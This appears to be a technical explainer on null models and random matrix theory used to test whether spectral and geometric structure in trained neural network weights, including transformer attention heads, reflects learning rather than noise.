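# Null models for deciding whether structure found in network weights is real

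## What a null model is, and what weights look like before training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the outputs are good. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often study its weights directly. They compute summary statistics (how heavy-tailed the values are, how much more a table stretches some directions than others, whether anything lines up with the coordinate axes) and treat unusual values as evidence of learning. But these statistics can also be computed for a table of pure noise, so a value means little without a comparison. A null model provides that comparison. It is a random process that keeps chosen features of the real weights and randomizes the rest, which shows the values the statistic takes without the structure in question.

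A language model's unembedding matrix holds one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final internal vector by this matrix to get one score per token. Researchers whitened the vectors in trained unembeddings, which means rescaling them so that they spread equally in every direction, and reported two geometric patterns. Concepts at successive levels of a hierarchy (animal, then mammal) stood at right angles, and categories such as kinds of animal formed simplices, the family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that these patterns show how the model learned to organize concepts, because nonsense categories form simplices too and the same analysis gives the same geometry on random, untrained unembeddings.

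Most of the apparent structure in untrained weights comes from high dimensionality. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 768$, the width of the language model GPT-2 small, that is 0.036, so most random pairs are within three degrees of perpendicular. A handful of random points in 768 dimensions also practically always forms a simplex.

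*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* counters that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles in the trained vectors. It adds a baseline with shuffled unembeddings, where a "category" might contain dog, sandwich and running, and its parent category those three plus France, scientist and diamond. The right angles remained because the smaller set was still contained in the larger one. Testing whether *meaning* produced them required removing that overlap as well.

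### Weights, spectra and the other objects of study

A weight matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns turns a list of $m$ numbers into a list of $n$ numbers. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) use a small image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units each in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, so the matrix between two consecutive hidden layers is 512 by 512 and has 262,144 entries. Before training, random initialisation deliberately fills this matrix with noise by drawing each entry independently from a fixed distribution. In this classifier the distribution is uniform, and its range depends on the layer's size, which gives roughly −0.077 to 0.077 for a 512 by 512 matrix.

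The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation:

$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots)\,V^{\top}.$$

The stretch factors $\nu_i$ are the singular values. The columns of $V$ are the input directions being stretched, and the columns of $U$ are the corresponding output directions. Both are called singular vectors. A matrix with 9, 6 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 9, 6 and 3, and its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. The spectrum of a matrix is the set of its singular values, or of their squares.

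An untrained matrix stretches some directions more than others. In the 512-by-512 layer, the singular values range from nearly 0 to about 2 and follow a distribution known in advance from random matrix theory (the Marchenko-Pastur law). The matrix therefore doubles one direction and nearly erases another before the network has learned anything about images. Without a baseline, someone could easily mistake this for learned structure.

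Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. For numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ with mean $\bar{x}$ it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3, and excess kurtosis is the amount above that. A set with equal numbers of +1 and −1 has kurtosis 1, the lowest possible value. A set of ninety-nine 0s and one 1 has kurtosis of about 98.

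Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. If the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 2), the next layer reads (1, 2). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Because the design doesn't favour any particular set of axes, researchers find it interesting when the axes of a real model do stand out.

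A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations (the vectors it computes on a given input) as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For example, it might replace a vector of 768 numbers with 3 times direction 12 plus 1.5 times direction 4,071. Such dictionaries need baselines as much as weights do. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) compares the cloud of directions in one dictionary with an isotropic random cloud, which spreads equally in every direction, and finds that the dictionary's cloud does not. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix follow a power law that is steepest in the middle layers.

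### Preserve, scramble, compare

Neuroscientists who study the brain's wiring face the same problem and describe the remedy in almost the same words. *Null models in network neuroscience* describes preserving some properties of a brain network while systematically randomising others. According to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, the most widely used version rewires the network so that every region keeps the same number of connections but they lead to different places. If the real brain still has more tightly knit clusters than its rewired copies, the number of connections each region has cannot explain the difference.

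For weight matrices there are three common ways to scramble, and a 3-by-3 example is enough to tell them apart. Start from the diagonal matrix above:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}9&0&0\\0&6&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Redrawing throws every entry away and samples new ones from, say, a Gaussian of similar size. Shuffling puts the nine existing entries in a random order. Rotating multiplies $W$ by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. One possible outcome of each, with the redrawn entries rounded to whole numbers, is

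$$W_{\text{redrawn}}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&5&1\\4&0&-3\\-1&3&6\end{pmatrix},\quad
W_{\text{shuffled}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&9&0\\0&6&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
W_{\text{rotated}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4&2\\6&2&-2\\-6&4&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation here is $Q=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\2&1&-2\\-2&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$, and the last matrix is $QW$.

| Matrix | Entries | Singular values | Kurtosis of entries |
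|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 6, 3 and six zeros | 9, 6, 3 | 3.1 |
| Redrawn | all new | 8.6, 4.1, 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Shuffled | the same nine | 11.0, 2.5, 0 | 3.1 |
| Rotated | all new, no zeros | 9, 6, 3 | 2.7 |

Shuffling keeps the same entries, and therefore the same kurtosis, but changes the spectrum. Rotating the matrix by multiplying on the left changes the entries but keeps the spectrum and the input singular vectors, and turns only the output singular vectors. Redrawing keeps only the matrix's shape and the rough size of its entries.

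A test can therefore never reject a null model that preserves the statistic being tested. Shuffling a matrix's entries leaves their kurtosis unchanged, and rotating the matrix leaves its spectrum unchanged, so comparing the original with such copies on those statistics can't provide evidence of structure. Redrawing the entries, by contrast, changes both their distribution and their arrangement, so a difference from the null could come from either.

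### Three claims that a rejected null may seem to support

When the statistic falls far outside the null range, people tend to conclude that the weights are not random, that training put the structure there, or that the structure matters for the network's task. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Showing that weights are not random only requires comparing them with some random process, such as a redraw or a shuffle. Even untrained weights can meet this standard. The untrained 512-by-512 layer has uniformly distributed entries, and a uniform distribution has kurtosis 1.8. For a Gaussian sample of 262,144 entries, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.01, so the layer's kurtosis is more than a hundred standard errors below the Gaussian value of 3. A test against a Gaussian redraw would overwhelmingly reject the null.

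To show that training produced the structure, we have to compare the trained network with the same network before training, or with fresh copies from the same initialisation. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of human brain responses. It uses random-weight models to test whether training improves the prediction of brain responses beyond what the architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and the fitted readout already provide. The paper distinguishes these models from a permutation null, which is made by reshuffling the data. To test the effect of training content, it compares models trained on children's stories with models trained on code, keeping everything else the same.

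Whether the structure matters to the task is harder, because no amount of scrambled weights can settle it. Training may leave marks that the network never uses. What helps is evidence from the task itself: remove the structure and see whether performance drops more than it does after removing something of equal size, or check the structure against parts whose job is already known. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, make a comparison of the latter sort alongside a random baseline. They study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 small each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream, and they score the overlap of two subspaces by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them:

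$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The score runs from 0 to 64. Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, so a raw score of 5 is no more than chance would produce. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore compare their scores with a reference distribution from random orthogonal subspaces. To link the scores to function, they use a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Earlier work had traced the roles of individual heads in that task by running the model on sentences. High overlaps joined heads that this work had already connected, such as one that suppresses the repeated name and one that copies the right name to the output. Because the earlier work relied on running the model, this agreement is evidence about function from outside the weights.

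### How a comparison goes wrong

A p-value is the probability that the null model would produce a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. With $B$ scrambled copies, the usual estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}\}}{B + 1},$$

which is the form that Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adopt for testing explanations of networks. With 100 copies the smallest possible value is 1/101, just under 0.01. It is not the probability that the weights are random, and a small one counts only against the particular null model behind it.

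A false positive is a detection where there is nothing to detect, and running more tests tends to produce more of them. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, is the standard cautionary example. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels (the small blocks that make up the image), 16 responded "significantly" at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. At that threshold, noise alone would produce about eight false positives on average. Noise in neighbouring voxels also tends to be correlated, so false positives form clusters that look like a brain region. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant,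 even at a lax threshold of 0.25.

The null hypothesis in the salmon study was reasonable. The mistake was to test it thousands of times without correcting for the number of tests. Many researchers were doing the same. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage*, about a quarter, had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

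Researchers usually correct for multiple testing by limiting either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive across all tests, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of detections that are false positives.

Weight analysis quickly runs into the same problem. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and 28,512 overlap scores if each pair gets one for queries, one for keys and one for values. At p < 0.001, about 29 of those scores would look like connections by chance alone. The simplest family-wise correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, and reaching such a small p-value by scrambling would take more than half a million scrambled copies of the network. A method that needs fewer copies is to record the *largest*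 score in each one and check whether the real network's largest score is higher.

A false negative is a failure to detect structure that is there. Thamm and colleagues describe a case that no statistic on the spectrum could detect. A student network is trained to imitate a teacher network that has the same architecture and random weights. A student that learns perfectly may end up with the teacher's weights, which pass every test of randomness even though the student learned them. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that in ordinary trained networks, too, a weight matrix can fit the random prediction well and still be the sum of noise and a small learned part.

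### Random matrices as a baseline in physics and finance

The use of a random matrix as the null case is older than large neural networks. In the 1950s physicists could measure the energy levels of heavy nuclei but did not know the Hamiltonian, the matrix that determines them. Eugene Wigner replaced the unknown matrix with a random one, and *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Physics* (2008) gives ignorance of the real matrix as the original reason for using random matrices. His theory could not predict any single level, but it did describe what the physicist Freeman Dyson called "the general appearance and the degree of irregularity of the level structure" (quoted in *Lectures on random matrix theory and symmetric spaces*). *From Quantum Systems to L-Functions* (2015) recounts that when Wigner presented his guess for the spacing between levels at a 1956 conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee,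 physicists had clearly resolved no more than 20 suitable levels in any one nucleus, too few for a proper test. A later collection of 1,726 spacings showed the predicted pattern, in which neighbouring levels are rarely very close together.

In finance, the random matrix became a null hypothesis in the strict sense. Correlations between stocks, estimated from a limited run of prices, show apparent patterns even if the stocks are unrelated. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for 406 stocks over 1,309 trading days with those expected from independent noise. After they fitted the variance of the noise, 94% of the eigenvalues fell within the range predicted for noise. The largest was about 25 times the predicted upper limit and corresponded to the whole market moving together.

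That result shows the correlations were not all noise. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2001) investigated what the rest of them meant. It examined the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lay beyond the random limit and found groups of stocks that matched familiar business sectors. The top two or three of these eigenvectors persisted for long stretches, while those closer to the random limit were less stable.

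Bernd Rosenow, who worked on that stock market study, also wrote the 2022 analysis of weight matrices with two other physicists. That analysis treats random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis" for neural networks. The approach carries over naturally, and in one respect it is easier to apply to networks than to nuclear physics or finance, because anyone who saved the initial weights can inspect the untrained network, whereas nobody can inspect a stock market before its correlations formed.

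## What random matrix theory predicts

The spectrum of a matrix of independent random numbers depends almost entirely on the matrix's shape and the standard deviation of its entries. For example, if a matrix has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, a shape found in mid-sized transformers, and its entries are drawn with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, its singular values will run from about 0.64 to about 1.92. Drawing new entries will give practically the same range.

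### The bulk and its edges

The middle of that range is roughly how much the matrix stretches nearly every input direction. When the matrix receives a random input of length 1, each of its 4,096 outputs is a random number with standard deviation 0.02, so the output has a length close to $0.02\sqrt{4096} = 1.28$. The top and bottom singular vectors are exceptions because they are the directions that the matrix stretches most and least, and a 1,024-dimensional space has enough directions for some to be stretched much more or less than 1.28 by chance.

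The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the size of that luck. For $N$ rows and $M$ columns, with $N \ge M$ and entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, the singular values fill the interval between

$$s_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\sqrt{N} \pm \sqrt{M}\right),$$

which in the example is $0.02 \times (64 \pm 32)$. Inside the interval their density is

$$p(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}}{\pi \sigma^2 M s}.$$

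The law is exact in the limit where $N$ and $M$ both grow and their ratio stays fixed. Many papers state it for the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$, which are the squared singular values divided by $N$. The edges are then $\sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N})^2$, or 0.0001 and 0.0009 for the example. A taller, thinner matrix has a narrower interval relative to its centre. In a square matrix, the lower edge reaches zero and the density of the singular values becomes a quarter circle.

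The distribution of singular values depends on the standard deviation of the matrix entries, but hardly on the shape of their distribution. As Thamm and colleagues note, uniform and Gaussian initialisation lead to the same distribution of singular values, even though a kurtosis test can easily distinguish them.

People tend to underestimate how widely chance alone can spread the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix. Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, considers ten observations of ten independent variables, each with variance 1. The true covariance matrix has eigenvalues all equal to 1, but the eigenvalues of a typical sample covariance matrix range from 0.003 to 3.07.

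### How far the largest value strays

In a finite matrix the largest singular value doesn't sit exactly on the edge. It varies from draw to draw, and its square is approximately

$$s_1^2 \approx \sigma^2(\mu + \tau X),$$

$$\mu = \left(\sqrt{N-\tfrac12}+\sqrt{M-\tfrac12}\right)^2, \qquad \tau = \left(\sqrt{N-\tfrac12}+\sqrt{M-\tfrac12}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-\frac12}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{M-\frac12}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

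Here $X$ follows the Tracy-Widom distribution for real matrices, which has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. In the example, one unit of $X$ moves the largest singular value by only 0.0036, so the largest singular value varies by about 0.005 between draws. It is typically about 1.915 and exceeds 1.927 roughly once in a hundred draws. A largest singular value of 2.0 would be overwhelming evidence against this null model.

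The edge is this sharp because neighbouring eigenvalues repel one another, which limits how much the largest one varies. Its relative fluctuations shrink like $N^{-2/3}$, faster than the $N^{-1/2}$ for an average of $N$ independent values.

Small matrices need more caution because noise alone can push the largest eigenvalue past the predicted upper edge. In Johnstone's ten-by-ten example, the edge is 4, but the Tracy-Widom approximation gives a 6% chance that noise will produce a largest eigenvalue of at least 4.25. Treating the edge as a hard limit would mean reporting 4.25 as an outlier. The approximation is good even for five variables.

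### Signals that stay inside the bulk

Suppose that training adds one simple pattern to the random matrix $W$, so that the new matrix is $W + \theta u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. When the input points along $v$, the added term contributes an output along $u$, scaled by $\theta$. This term has rank one, and $\theta$ is its only nonzero singular value.

If $\theta$ is small, the largest singular value stays at the edge as though nothing had happened. An outlier appears only above the critical strength

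$$\theta_c = \sigma (NM)^{1/4},$$

about 0.91 in the example. Above it, the outlier sits at

$$s_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 N)(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 M)}}{\theta}.$$

This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold, named after the mathematicians who found the transition for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The version for rectangular matrices comes from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, who also worked out how closely the top singular vectors of the combined matrix match the true directions $v$ and $u$. For the example their formulas give:

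| Signal strength $\theta$ | Signal's squared norm, relative to the noise | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with $v$ (input) | Squared cosine with $u$ (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.02% | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.05% | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.06% | 1.93 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1.28 | 0.10% | 2.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2.56 | 0.39% | 2.95 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

An outlier's singular value is always larger than the strength of the signal behind it, because noise adds to the stretch. In the table, a signal of strength 1.28 appears as 2.02. An outlier's singular vectors can also be poor copies of what was learned. At strength 1.28, the output vector is still about 52 degrees from the true direction, so a researcher who tries to interpret it is interpreting mostly noise.

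The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, about 1,678 here. A signal at the threshold accounts for $1/\sqrt{NM}$ of that, or one part in 2,048. Twenty orthogonal patterns, each just below the threshold, would together hold nearly 1% of the squared norm without producing an outlier.

Such a pattern can still dominate the layer's output along $u$ when the input lies along $v$. The random part of the matrix contributes a number with standard deviation 0.02 to that output, while a signal of strength 0.9 contributes 0.9, which is 45 times as much. Someone who already knew $u$ and $v$ could find the pattern by computing $u^\top W v$. It doesn't stand out in the spectrum because the largest singular value is the maximum of this quantity over all pairs of unit vectors, and noise alone reaches 1.92 for some pair. A spectrum that looks random therefore doesn't show that the matrix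 contains no learned structure.

Economists encountered this threshold before they had the theory to explain it. Johnstone recounts a 1989 simulation in which Stephen Brown generated stock returns from four independent factors, calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange. Brown could identify only one factor, the market as a whole, from the largest eigenvalues. Matthew Harding later showed that the other three fell below the critical strength for the number of stocks and time periods in the simulation, so their eigenvalues did not separate from the bulk.

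The threshold depends on the noise as well as on the signal. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a recipe that works for many kinds of noise matrix $X$, provided that the signal's directions are unrelated to the noise. An outlier appears at the value $z$ above the bulk that solves

$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Tr}\frac{z}{z^2 I - XX^\top} \times \frac{1}{M}\operatorname{Tr}\frac{z}{z^2 I - X^\top X} = \frac{1}{\theta^2},$$

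and if no such $z$ exists, the signal stays hidden. Both traces depend only on the singular values of $X$, so a researcher can evaluate them on a simulated null. For a random orthogonal matrix, which some networks use as their starting point, all singular values equal 1 and there is no threshold at all. Any signal then produces an outlier at $(\theta + \sqrt{\theta^2+4})/2$. A signal of strength 0.1 would show up at 1.05, in plain sight, because the noise has no spread in which to hide it.

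### Spacings and singular vectors

The theory also describes the fine detail of the bulk. To study it, researchers first "unfold" the spectrum, rescaling it locally so that the average spacing between singular values is 1 everywhere. Thamm and colleagues do this by smoothing the observed density over a window of 15 singular values and replacing each value with its expected rank under the smoothed curve.

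The gaps $s$ between neighbours then follow, to a very good approximation, the Wigner surmise

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{\pi s^2}{4}\right).$$

As with the nuclear energy levels, very small gaps are rare. Fewer than 1% are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with nearly 10% for points scattered independently on a line.

Over longer stretches the theory predicts the number variance, which measures how much the count of singular values in an interval fluctuates. If a long interval holds $l$ of them on average, the formula that Thamm and colleagues use for the variance comes to

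$$\Sigma^2(l) \approx 0.44 + 0.203 \ln l.$$

For $l = 10$ the number variance is 0.91, so an interval that should contain ten singular values nearly always contains between eight and twelve. For independent points the variance would be 10. The slow, logarithmic growth reflects order across many neighbours and makes the number variance a more demanding test than the gaps. The number variance also depends on the smoothing window. Unfolding breaks down when the interval is much longer than the window, so Thamm and colleagues stop their plots before that point.

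The singular vectors of a Gaussian random matrix point in uniformly random directions, so the entries of a vector with $m$ components look like independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. Physicists call this null distribution the Porter-Thomas distribution. In the example, an input singular vector has 1,024 entries with a standard deviation of about 0.031.

A common summary of how far a vector departs from this is the inverse participation ratio,

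$$\mathrm{IPR}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i^4,$$

for a vector of length 1. If $k$ entries share the length equally and the rest are zero, the ratio is $1/k$, so its inverse counts the coordinates that take part. It is also kurtosis in other units. When the entries average zero,

$$\kappa = m \times \mathrm{IPR}(v),$$

and a random vector, whose kurtosis is 3, has a ratio of about $3/m$, or 0.0029 for 1,024 entries. A vector spread equally over ten coordinates has a ratio of 0.1 and a kurtosis of about 102.

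Sampling error is modest for any one vector, because the kurtosis of 1,024 Gaussian numbers has a standard error of about 0.15. But the matrix has 1,024 input singular vectors, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 51 of them even in pure noise. Thamm and colleagues average the p-values over neighbouring vectors and look for a trend along the spectrum, which scattered false positives would not produce.

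### Why agreement with the spacing law says little

The Wigner surmise looks like a precise signature of randomness. Its key ingredient, the scarcity of small gaps, needs very little randomness, as a two-by-two symmetric matrix shows. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues separated by $\sqrt{(a-c)^2 + 4b^2}$. They coincide only if $a = c$ and $b = 0$ at the same time. If the pair $(a-c,\ 2b)$ varies smoothly around zero, the chance that it lands within distance $s$ of that point is proportional to the area of a small disc, and so to $s^2$. The density of gaps near zero is then proportional to $s$, just as in the surmise. The argument doesn't require the entries to be independent, to have equal variances or to have mean zero. In a large matrix, two singular values that come close to each other behave in much the same way.

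Unfolding erases the overall shape of the spectrum, including any heavy tail, before the test begins, so the test shows little more than whether neighbouring singular values mix with each other.

Many structured matrices also have the local singular-value spacings expected of a random matrix. Adding a single strong pattern to a random matrix with 1,024 singular values moves one of them out of the bulk and leaves each of the others between its old neighbours, so the remaining 1,023 still pass a spacing test. Multiplying random matrices changes the density of the spectrum considerably, but Gu (2025) proves in *Global and local limits for products of rectangular Ginibre matrices* that, for complex Gaussian factors, the local statistics in the bulk follow the same universal law (the sine kernel) as for a single matrix.

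Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A matrix made of many non-interacting blocks would fail, since singular values from different blocks don't repel each other. Passing only rules out that kind of separation.

Thamm and colleagues take agreement with the surmise as a sign that most of a trained matrix is still random. The spacing test alone can't support that reading, because a matrix could change everywhere during training and still pass. Their singular-vector tests support it better. They also acknowledge that the initial noise can hide a small learned change, and they suggest subtracting the initial weights and analysing the difference, which is good advice when those weights have been saved.

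### When noise breaks the simple law

The Marchenko-Pastur edge is often used as a quick cut-off between noise and learned structure. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), for example, counts every singular value above the edge in an attention matrix as signal, but cautions that the cut-off is only approximate for trained weights. However, several kinds of matrix have singular values above the edge even though they contain no learned structure, and each kind needs a different null model.

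The simplest cause of an outlier is a nonzero mean. Adding 0.001 to every entry of the example matrix shifts each entry by only one twentieth of the standard deviation. But the added constant matrix is a rank-one signal with strength $0.001 \times \sqrt{4096 \times 1024} = 2.05$, more than twice the threshold, so it produces an outlier at about 2.53. Any mean larger than 0.00044 would produce one.

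This outlier is easy to recognise because the entries of its singular vectors nearly all have the same sign. A search for unusually large inverse participation ratios would miss it, because a constant vector has a ratio of $1/m$, below the random value of $3/m$. To correct for the outlier, one can subtract the mean before computing the spectrum or redraw the entries with the same mean.

Unequal variances move the whole edge of the spectrum. If one row in twenty has three times the standard deviation of the others and the total squared norm is unchanged, the upper edge rises from 1.92 to about 2.59, and dozens of singular values lie beyond the old edge. A matrix can have such rows from the start if it was stacked from blocks initialised at different scales. Johnstone reports results by Noureddine El Karoui that extend the Tracy-Widom law to many cases with unequal variances, with a new centre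 and scale. A simpler null in practice is to redraw each row with its own standard deviation, or to shuffle the entries within each row. The same methods work for columns. If training itself made the rows unequal, such a null takes that inequality as given and tests only for structure beyond it.

Heavy-tailed entries are the third case. A single large entry is also a rank-one signal, with a strength equal to its size. In the example, an entry crosses the threshold at 0.91, or 45 standard deviations. The largest entry in a Gaussian matrix of this size is only about 5 standard deviations, far below the threshold. If one entry were 1.28, it would produce an outlier at 2.02, and about 60% of the squared length of that outlier's input vector would be in one coordinate. The same entry would raise the kurtosis of the whole matrix from 3 to about 7.

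This also explains where heavy tails start to matter. If the probability density of the entries falls off like $1/|x|^{1+\mu}$, the largest of $NM$ entries grows like $(NM)^{1/\mu}$, while the threshold grows like $(NM)^{1/4}$. For $\mu$ below 4, the largest entries outgrow the threshold, and noise alone produces outliers. The entries' kurtosis also becomes infinite at $\mu = 4$. Even for $\mu$ above 4, the spectral edge of a finite matrix has heavy-tailed fluctuations that make it hard to tell from a tail, according to *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. Below $\mu = 2$, the entries have infinite variance, and the whole spectrum becomes a power law with no edge.

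For tail exponents between 2 and 4, that paper also describes the limiting spectrum as a power law, which overstates the effect for independent entries. The Marchenko-Pastur law requires only finite variance, so in the limit the bulk keeps its usual shape and the share of singular values outside it goes to zero. A histogram of singular values from a finite matrix can still look like a power law.

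The natural null for heavy tails is an element-wise shuffle, because it keeps every large entry. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, shuffle trained weight matrices this way and look for singular values beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge, which they call "correlation traps". The name is a little misleading, since the shuffle destroys any correlation between positions. An outlier in the shuffled matrix must come from the values of the entries, such as a few very large ones or a nonzero mean. In either case, the plain Marchenko-Pastur edge is the wrong baseline for the original matrix.

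A different approach builds the heavy tail into the random model. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) proposes a family called the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur ensemble as a model of trained networks. The ensemble can describe heavy-tailed spectra after training, but its built-in tail makes it less suitable as a null for testing whether training produced the tail.

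### Products of matrices

Attention heads raise a problem that adjusting the mean or the variances will not fix. A head computes how much one token should attend to another by multiplying one token's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. The score depends on the two matrices only through their product, so researchers often study the spectrum of that product. In GPT-2 small the product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but it has at most 64 nonzero singular values because each head's query and key vectors have only 64 dimensions.

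Its entries are not independent, even if those of the query and key matrices are. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derive an equation for the spectrum of such products. For a $d$-by-$h$ matrix times an $h$-by-$d$ matrix with entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, it becomes

$$\frac{(g+1)^2\left(\frac{d}{h}\,g+1\right)}{g} = \frac{z}{\sigma^4 d h},$$

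where $z$ stands for a squared singular value and $g(z)$ is a function that encodes the moments of the spectrum. The edges lie where the left-hand side, as a function of $g$, stops falling and starts rising or the reverse. With $d = 768$, $h = 64$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, this happens at $g \approx 0.184$ and $g \approx -0.226$, and the nonzero singular values run from 0.19 to 0.44.

Treating the product as an ordinary 768-by-768 random matrix with entries of the same variance would put the Marchenko-Pastur edge at 0.177. All 64 nonzero singular values would then count as outliers, even though the head is untrained. Using the law for a 768-by-64 matrix with the same total squared norm would account for the bottleneck. The predicted range would then be 0.22 to 0.40, which is closer but still too narrow at both ends.

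Simulations agree with the theory. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post on work still in progress, multiplies random matrices of GPT-2's dimensions and finds singular values beyond the single-matrix limit. The correction is modest, but it matters for borderline values that someone might otherwise report as learned.

For square matrices, the effect is larger and the formulas are simpler. *Product of Ginibre matrices* (Penson and Życzkowski, 2011) gives the exact spectrum for a product of any number of square Gaussian matrices. For a single matrix, this is the Marchenko-Pastur law. When the squared singular values are scaled to average 1, their moments are the Fuss-Catalan numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, and the upper edge of their distribution is 4 for one matrix and 6.75 for a product of two.

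The right null model for the product of the query and key matrices comes from redrawing or shuffling each matrix separately, then multiplying them. Shuffling the entries of the product itself would destroy the low-rank bottleneck and repeat the 0.177 mistake.

The entries of the attention pattern are even less independent than the scores, because the model computes them by exponentiating the scores and dividing each row by its sum (softmax), which makes every row add up to 1. *Mind the Gap* (2024) modelled the pattern in an untrained network as a matrix of independent random numbers with each row rescaled to sum to 1, which leads to a Marchenko-Pastur bulk. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, show that the real softmax pattern has a different bulk, because the scores come from a product and depend on one another.

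Hayase and colleagues prove that, for orthogonal inputs, the bulk of the attention matrix's singular values matches that of a simpler matrix. This simpler matrix is the query-key scores multiplied by $\beta$, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $e^{\beta^2} - 1 - \beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the factor the model applies to the scores before exponentiating them. If the attention matrix's entries were independent, the upper edge of the rescaled squared singular values would be $4(e^{\beta^2}-1)$, or 6.9 for $\beta = 1$. The simpler matrix gives about 9.0 when its dimensions are square. The proof covers a fixed $\beta$. In simulations at very large $\beta$, where each token attends almost only to its highest-scoring partner, the spectrum is quite different, with clumps at whole numbers.

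An untrained attention pattern also has an outlier because its rows sum to 1. This keeps one singular value close to 1 however large the matrix is, while the bulk shrinks as the context grows. Simulations with 1,000 tokens also show a few smaller outliers, which Hayase and colleagues tentatively attribute to the curvature of the exponential and which their theorem doesn't cover. The right baseline for finding learned outliers is therefore the spectrum obtained by running the same inputs through freshly drawn query and key matrices and applying the same softmax.

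## Trained spectra measured against the random-matrix prediction

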